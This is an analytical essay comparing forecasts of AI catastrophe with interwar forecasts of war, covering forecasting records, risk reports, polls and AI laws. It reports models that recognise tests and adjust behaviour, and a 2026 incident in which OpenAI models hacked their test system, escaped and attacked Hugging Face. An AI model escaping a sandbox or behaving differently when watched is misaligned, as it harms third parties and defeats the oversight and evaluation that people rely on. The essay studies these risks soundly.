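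Yudkowsky and Soares have critics among people who share their worry. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that an AI with imperfect aims would not necessarily have goals that require killing everyone, and that they give too little weight to what engineers can learn from earlier, weaker systems. The second objection is weaker if a dangerous system arrives suddenly, because engineers would have less chance to learn from the systems before it.

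In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project published a list of points they agreed on in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", roughly an AI that can do almost anything a person can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved. They disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is near.

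METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, provided new evidence on that question. Lifland and colleagues report that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. This is evidence against the view that AI would not soon speed up its own development, but it doesn't show that hospitals and factories will adopt AI any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept the estimate and keep most of their argument. Christiano's scenario, however, does not depend on widespread adoption. He told Patel that people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

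### Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

Early forecasts of AI were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals kept hiring them. He later said that he had been thinking only of reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

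More recent forecasts have mostly erred the other way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, ran a four-month tournament for 169 people. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear war and other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In 2025 the institute checked the questions whose deadlines had passed. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved by the summer of 2025.

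| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21% | 9% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

Superforecasters did worse than specialists in every row. On the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident misses, the penalty for the Olympiad result was about 2.5 for the specialists and about 3.8 for the superforecasters. The forecasters expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

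The institute's 2025 study of biological risk found the same error. It asked 46 biologists and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but when the institute had the test run, an OpenAI model released that April already matched the virologists. Forecasts from the institute's standing panel of several hundred experts, which has answered questions about AI every month since 2025, are harder to judge. Its typical member expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, and nobody can check that for four years.

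AI researchers' forecasts have also changed quickly. Katja Grace and colleagues asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast in 2022 was a 50% chance by 2060. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, it was a 50% chance by 2047. The two dates are 13 years apart, which is too large a shift for both forecasts to have been good.

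*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. Like Wells's novel, it gives a precise date for the sake of the story. Unlike Wells, Kokotajlo and his colleagues said how seriously to take the date. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimate was somewhat later.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, progress they had expected to take twelve months would take about eighteen and a half. In July they raised the figure to 75 per cent. They were grading their own forecasts, and the result depended on how they averaged. The median across individual predictions was 84 per cent, but they thought it a worse indicator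 and led with the less flattering figure.

Their later forecasts moved in both directions as evidence came in. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they took METR's estimate to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance.

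The 1.7 fits METR's figures, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. But METR had said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and the same calculation for that range gives a speed-up from AI of between about 1.2 and 2.4. At the lower end, the August model would have been much less wrong and the case for 2027 would be weaker. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence for 2027, such as Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI can do, but said that METR's estimate influenced them most.

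Kokotajlo also has a famous success. In 2021 he described what he expected of the next five years, and *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, judges that the result could pass for a slightly garbled history. The forecast impressed people enough that OpenAI hired him a year later. That is a reason to listen to him, but his example is also selected by outcome, since other people made forecasts in 2021 and those who were wrong did not go on to found well-known forecasting groups because of them.

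### Why forecasts of catastrophe remain unscored

Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the questions that had come due from its 2022 tournament hardly depended on how worried they were. The typical AI specialist in the tournament gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Four months of argument, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, did not bring the two groups much closer.

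A forecast of catastrophe combines the chance that AI gains some ability with the chance that disaster follows if it does, and only the first has been tested. The biology study separated the two. Its typical expert put the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent once AI could match the virologists. Since AI already could, the experts' own figures implied the higher risk. A few years without such an epidemic will not show whether 1.5 per cent is right.

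If Christiano's deadline passes without a takeover, that will be only limited evidence against his forecast. Suppose someone thinks Christiano's even odds of a takeover within three years and a doubter's 1 per cent are equally likely to be right. If there is no takeover by the end of November 2029, her confidence in Christiano's view should fall, by Bayes' rule, from 50 per cent to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.495), or about 34 per cent. If a takeover does happen, there may be nobody left to record it. The public record of such warnings could therefore show mostly false alarms even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated. Historians of 1939 did not face this problem, because most people in every country that fought survived the war.

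### An outside estimate of present danger

Other forecasts concern the AI systems companies already have. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in mid-July. According to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the 186-page report covers three routes to catastrophe: AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical or biological weapons.

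The first route is the closest to Christiano's fear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in its chapter on this route that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment across all their behaviour is "very unlikely". It also acknowledges that the models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A Brier score requires a numerical probability, so it cannot be applied to words like "unlikely", which British intelligence staffs in the 1930s used in the same way.

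In October, METR published a review of that chapter, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and did not trust Anthropic's methods to detect a higher risk.

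The reasoning resembles Rumbold's assessment of Germany in 1933. He thought Hitler was not dangerous that year because Germany was too weak to fight, which was correct only while Germany remained weak. METR's verdict does not imply that AI systems have hostile aims, but it will no longer hold as capabilities grow, and Anthropic's report covers only models from one date.

In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Christiano's 10 per cent for the next year is consistent with these reviews, because he was forecasting future systems and METR was judging the July models.

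### What interest rates imply about AI

Fear of ruin may not lower bond prices, but it should make people save less, as Hélène Rey argued about the Cuban missile crisis. The economist Joel Slemrod found some support for this in the 1980s, showing that Americans had tended to save less in years when atomic scientists rated the danger of nuclear war higher.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish apply the same idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. In a simple version of their model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

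*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *h*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the yearly growth they expect in their spending, *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *h* is the yearly risk that they will not be alive to spend what they saved. With *ρ* at 1 per cent, *θ* at 1, *g* at 2 per cent and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3 per cent.

If everyone shared Christiano's even odds over three years and expected to lose everything in a takeover, the equivalent constant risk would be (ln 2)/3, or 23 per cent a year, and the interest rate would be about 26 per cent. If they instead expected AI to make them ten times richer within ten years, *g* would be (ln 10)/10, also 23 per cent, and the interest rate would be about 24 per cent. Both expectations raise interest rates, so the method does not require knowing whether investors think AI will be good or bad.

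In 2023 long-term American bonds that protect against inflation paid about 1 to 2.5 per cent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect either kind of transformation for decades. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested this further by following bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Under the same kind of economic model, this fall means that investors had come to think extreme outcomes less likely or had lowered their forecasts of growth.

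There were only about fifteen releases, and bond traders were also watching central banks and inflation in the same weeks. Few people who fear a takeover are rich enough to move the price of government debt by saving less, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which lowers interest rates. Still, it seems unlikely that many investors in 2024 shared the warners' view.

The investors could still have been wrong. Bond prices did not clearly show fear of war until about eighteen months before September 1939, and Chadefaux found that investors had tended to underestimate the risk of war for two centuries. If markets usually react this late, calm bond prices in 2024 would be nearly as likely with a catastrophe coming in 2029 as without one. Shares in AI companies are as ambiguous a guide as shares in Vickers were in the 1930s.

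### What the public fears

Unlike the bond market, the polls show concern about AI. Roser (2026) compares five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and finds more unfavourable than favourable views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited and 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited.

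As Roser notes, the middle answer lowers the share on each side. If Pew had published results only for people who chose a side, as Gallup did with Russia and Germany, its result would coincidentally have matched his, 85 to 15.

In other polls, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), and 73 per cent told Quinnipiac in September that they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Democrats and Republicans differ more on AI than they did on the question of war in 1939, when they gave nearly identical answers. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans call the risks very serious.

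Unlike Gallup's 1939 question about war, these questions did not ask for a forecast. A person can be very concerned about AI and think a takeover only 2 per cent likely, since even a small chance of extinction is a good reason for concern. To compare the public with Christiano, a pollster would have to ask people how likely a takeover is by a given date. Gallup's 1939 series suggests that the answers would also rise and fall with the news.

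### A declared enemy and a technology

Hitler had published his aims in *Mein Kampf*, and Rumbold could compare the book with what the German government was doing. By 3 September 1939, people in London knew who the enemy was. No AI system has announced a plan of conquest. Christiano expects that if one tried to take control, people would disagree about what they were seeing. In Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he says that a person in the street might not know whether AI, a government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

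The AI companies, by contrast, have said what they intend to build. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that the company is aiming for superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". Nobody has to infer that aim from secret reports. People disagree about whether the companies can build it and what it would do.

Researchers can also put an AI system through thousands of staged situations and see how it behaves, which no diplomat could do with Hitler. This should make AI easier to forecast, but Christiano warned in the same lectures that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the tester. Cotra adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the standard tests. A good result from a system that knows it is being tested has the same weakness as the peaceful speech by Hitler that some members of Parliament welcomed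 in May 1935.

### Twenty years and three

The attack on Poland came twenty years after the Treaty of Versailles and more than six years after Rumbold's despatch. Rowe's warning about air defence led to a working chain of radar stations in about five years. Lifland and colleagues published their forecasts for 2027 with little more than a year left to respond, so if the forecasts are right, a response as quick as Britain's radar programme would come too late.

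The 1930s also had visible stages, from German conscription to the fall of Prague, and each gave people a reason to revise their opinions. Christiano thinks AI has had something similar, and said that events in the previous three to six months were roughly what he would expect shortly before something very bad. That is weak evidence unless he had written down beforehand which events he meant, because Fischhoff's students also found that the facts fitted whatever outcome they had in mind. Lifland and colleagues did better here because they published their 4 per cent figure before METR's estimate came out.

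Short deadlines make it easier to catch a bad forecast. Keynes's readers could argue for decades about whether he was right, but by January 2028 it should be fairly clear whether the AI Futures Project was right about the superhuman researcher. A clear failure would damage its reputation, a risk Bainville never faced.

### One earlier war and no earlier takeover

Richardson's list of wars would have given a forecaster in 1919 a base rate of about 1 per cent a year. There is no such record for AI takeovers. Laplace's rule, a standard method for such cases, adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record. If we start counting when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, four years have passed without a takeover, and the rule gives a 1 in 6 risk for the fifth. If we start in 1956, when the field of AI got its name, seventy years have passed and the risk is 1 in 72, though for most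 of that time no computer could have attempted a takeover. The answer depends almost entirely on the starting date.

People therefore argue from comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and no earlier technology has seized power. Hinton and others compare it to the arrival of a more intelligent species, and few animals have fared well under human control. Neither group can show that its comparison is the right one. The interwar forecasters disagreed about Germany, but they all compared it with other countries, which sometimes go to war.

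### Forecasters who build the thing

Most interwar forecasters did not help cause the war they predicted. Many people who warn about AI have worked on it, and some still do. This gives them better information, but it also makes part of what they say a statement of intent, because a company that expects to build superhuman AI by a certain year is spending billions to make that happen. Hitler's talk of war by 1943–45 was a forecast of the same kind. He had more control over the date than anyone, yet the war began in 1939, four years early.

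Self-interest could push an AI company's forecasts in either direction. Calling its product dangerously powerful advertises it, but admitting to a serious present danger invites governments to stop the company. The dispute over Anthropic shows how hard it is to judge such motives. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reprints an exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, lists the company's $500 billion in computing deals and its retreat from a promise to slow down on its own if it could not show that its models were safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responds by citing sacrifices the company made out of caution, including delaying a powerful model, and argues that a company has to be among the leaders to influence the rest.

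A warning deserves more weight when it goes against the warner's interests. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation attached to OpenAI, yet he wants AI companies to stop working on better algorithms for now, which is unlikely to help OpenAI's business. It is hard to dismiss either man's warnings as a sales pitch. They could still be mistaken, and both have spent years among people who share their fears.

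Outsiders have less to gain, but they see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that moved the AI Futures Project's forecast to 2027, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR also says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers must therefore take the estimate largely on trust. The British government opened its files after thirty years, so historians could check what Baldwin had told Parliament about German aircraft, but no law obliges an AI company to open its files.

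## Experiments and cases on how AI warnings are received

Historians can only guess what Chamberlain's Cabinet would have done in 1938 without the forecasts of mass bombing. Researchers can give an AI warning to one group of people, withhold it from another and compare their answers. Most participants in these experiments are members of the public who answer online surveys for pay, so the results are better evidence about voters than about presidents or chief executives. Researchers have to judge how governments and companies react to warnings by looking at what those institutions have done.

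### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argues that talk of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objects that executives and technologists dominate the debate, and it quotes Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, who says that letters by industry leaders draw boundaries around who counts as an expert. The institute, a New York research group on the social effects of AI, has posted part of the editorial on its website. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay criticizing the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

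In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the related claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second. Each participant read either five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

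| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause an existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck alone. Only the −0.42 supports the idea of distraction, and it narrowly failed the corrected test. The third experiment did not replicate it. The estimate there was +0.11 with a p-value of 0.45, which implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a true fall of 0.42 in that experiment is very unlikely. The extinction headlines had a small effect, since 0.28 is 7 per cent of the distance between the ends of a five-point scale.

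This is good evidence that a few headlines do not distract individual readers, but it doesn't address Kak's complaint about who gets heard. A parliamentary committee can hold a limited number of hearings, and one on extinction could replace one on biased hiring software even if no voters had changed their minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of related research, likewise concludes that the effect on institutions' agendas and funding remains an open question.

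*Nature*'s point about competition between countries has some historical support. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the American government responded by starting its own research.

### What makes a warning persuasive

In October 2025 Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last.

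The method ranks messages against one another, so the theme in last place may still persuade people. Each theme also had only three messages, and one odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign groups and wanted a message that would mobilise people.

They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. The first explanation is doubtful, because Many Labs 4, a replication project across more than a dozen laboratories, failed to reproduce a classic experiment on reminders of death. The last explanation is more convincing. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved its audience, many of whom remembered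 the bombed cities of the Second World War. Londoners who feared bombers in 1938 could likewise remember the German raids of 1917.

A nearer date does not seem to make a warning more effective. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, giving the year as 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group got no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that, across all 2,440 participants, the three warnings taken together increased concern about unemployment but did not change support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

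Of the three dates tested in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only 2060 significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable. A significant result for one date and not for the other two doesn't show that the dates had different effects. But if near dates do sound less credible, the AI Futures Project, which expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, will find it harder to convince people than someone who says 2060.

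Stating a probability can also lower concern. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of outcomes such as human extinction. That figure would alarm a listener who had guessed 1 per cent but reassure one who had guessed 20. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which Nate Soares co-wrote, surveyed 89 people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50 per cent before it to 70 per cent after, so quoting the researchers' median to them would probably have lowered their estimates. The study had no control group, and people who come to such a talk are unlike the general public.

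Warnings may also affect people's confidence in safety measures. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, participants thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The data on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not, and the data on testing were 37 times more likely. The results were inconclusive on whether opinions had shifted about the possibility of people losing control of AI.

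Hou and colleagues compared these people's answers only with their own earlier answers. The questions about testing also differed before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order, so the change in questions may explain some of the fall. If the fall is real, it is a problem for campaigners, because many of the laws they want depend on testing.

The messenger matters too, although the evidence is weaker. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to show their reactions. The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies build AI. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this script fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Both groups supported six specific measures, such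 as compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general.

### False alarms and trust

Churchill's alarm over India gave ministers an excuse to discount what he said about Germany. Tornado warnings make it easier to study whether people usually stop listening to warners after false alarms, because American forecasters issue thousands a year and about three in four are false.

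In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning, so some other difference between the areas might explain part of the result.

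In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found little sign of such an effect. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions did not match their county's record. The county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. People may misreport what they do during a warning, but the surveys cast doubt on the simplest explanation of the casualty figures, that residents keep track of false alarms and start ignoring warnings.

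In a 2015 experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Those who also saw the probability of frost followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference.

These results carry over to AI only in part. A tornado warning comes from one official source, expires within about an hour and requires people to go to the basement. Warnings about AI come from many people, who disagree with one another, often set no deadline and ask governments to give up money or military advantage. Participants in the frost experiment could learn from repeated trials how much to trust the figures, but nobody can do that with forecasts of an AI takeover. Anyone who reads Christiano's 10 per cent chance of a takeover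 within a year as a prediction that it will happen will probably call it a false alarm next November.

Critics already accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf, often citing warnings whose forecast period has not ended. In 2023 Hinton said AI might become more intelligent than people within 5 to 20 years, so his warning cannot be called a false alarm before 2043.

A better example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released that version in November, after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller ones. OpenAI had presented the delay partly as an experiment in caution, but many people saw it as an alarm about a harmless program. If false alarms damage trust in AI warnings, the ones about existing products probably do the most damage, because the public can check them.

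### Waiting for an accident

Some people think governments will act on AI only after an accident that everyone can see. An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the models instead hacked the system running the test, broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face told the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, and many people called the attack a "warning shot".

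In its second round of focus groups, in August, Engagious replaced the chief executives' warnings with an account of this attack. Participants in the first round had treated catastrophic risks as conjecture, while those in the second found them plausible, and many were horrified. The firm also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Support for the six measures had already been high in the first round, so the attack seems to have changed people's views of AI's dangers more than their views on what governments should do.

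British policy in 1939 supports the belief that accidents prompt action more than warnings do, since ministers rebuilt the army only after Prague fell, despite five years of accurate advice. The response to ozone depletion is a mixed case. In 1978 the United States acted on a calculation and banned most spray cans that used the harmful gases, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But governments did not agree to the more expensive step of phasing out the gases internationally until two years after that report.

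Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a clear warning will come. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book written in August 2025, they argue that an AI capable of taking over would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any earlier accident would come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say they had to build a stronger AI to defend against the next one. Small incidents could also get people used to the danger, so that each escape attempt would be more competent than the last but less newsworthy.

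They also doubt that engineers could learn enough from an AI accident. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Nobody can yet trace an AI's behaviour to a faulty part in this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares finally argue that shocks often produce little change, or the wrong change. Some scientists think a laboratory accident may have started the Covid-19 pandemic, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued in most of the world in 2025. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an accident helps only if people in government have already prepared a good response.

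The Hugging Face attack partly fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account. A system too weak to take over carried it out, and most people in Engagious' focus groups had never heard of it. But they saw the point when someone explained it to them, so Yudkowsky and Soares may be too pessimistic about whether the public can learn from a limited accident.

### Laws and promises

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI systems. The details below come from The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

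| Measure | Status | What companies have to do, or have promised | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Binding | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding | Publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding | Much as in California, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
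| White House accord | Voluntary | Set up internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards | Signed September 2026 |

California's law responds directly to warnings of catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include an AI model evading its developer's control. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set a similar threshold of 100 people or $1 billion. The Illinois law targets the same large developers.

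The California and New York laws came before the Hugging Face attack. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in the month of the attack, so the attack probably had little influence on that law. Lawmakers can act without a visible accident, though their requirements have been modest. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to test the largest models for catastrophic risks and remain able to shut them down. Someone who accepts Christiano's even odds of a takeover within three years would be unlikely to think incident reports are enough.

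There is also little sign that public fear of extinction produced these laws. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", and that hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. Although searches are only a rough measure of concern, they suggest that the laws owe more to experts, campaigners and legislators than to a worried public.

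Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main commitments, which appear in the table. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the companies promised protections against unintended access to computer systems, and that President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The promise about unintended access would make sense as a response to the attack, but that does not prove the attack prompted it.

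Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Reuters' December report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the companies agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies could miss these deadlines without breaking any law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

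### The OpenAI dismissals

Insiders have the best evidence about AI systems but the most to lose by sharing it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

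The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator what it needed, and a company could enforce the rule more strictly against people whose views it found inconvenient. To choose between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages and the rules, and know how OpenAI had treated other staff who broke those rules. Chamberlain removed Vansittart from the top post at the Foreign Office both for his unwelcome warnings and for his part in the failed Ethiopian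 plan, and historians needed the government's files to work that out.

California's SB 53 may not help in such cases, because it protects employees who report serious dangers to public authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate, and METR is neither. If other researchers conclude that they could lose their jobs for talking frankly with evaluators, they will say less, and their silence would be weaker evidence that the company's systems are safe.

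### Do companies warn in order to sell?

Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) suggests that alarming talk from the heads of AI companies may put off consumers but win over investors and large business customers. It gives the example of Alex Karp, head of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. He predicts severe disruption from AI and argues that national security requires accepting the risk.

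*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why fear and investment rose together, which is that ChatGPT increased investment in AI and the faster development that followed made people more worried. It adds that OpenAI's agreements with its staff restricted discussion of every kind of harm, which would be odd for a company trying to advertise the danger of its products. Many of the gravest warnings also come from people with nothing to sell, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

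Warnings are easy for a company to issue, so a worried company and a cynical one might issue the same ones. A company's response to binding rules is better evidence of its sincerity. Altman signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year, saying it preferred federal rules. This fits the suspicion that the warnings are cynical, though a company can sincerely fear a danger and dislike a particular bill. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in September 2025 fits that suspicion less well, but Anthropic already published a safety framework and so had less to change than some of its rivals.

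People who warn from outside the companies have backers too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Campaigners now also pay popular online creators. One group, ControlAI, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series *SciShow* that got 1.8 million views. Its founder says the public does not know about the danger.

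If the person giving a warning stands to gain from it, that is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not make the warning false. Lloyd George's warning of March 1919 about Germans under Polish rule also helped him argue against the French, but the war did begin in Poland.
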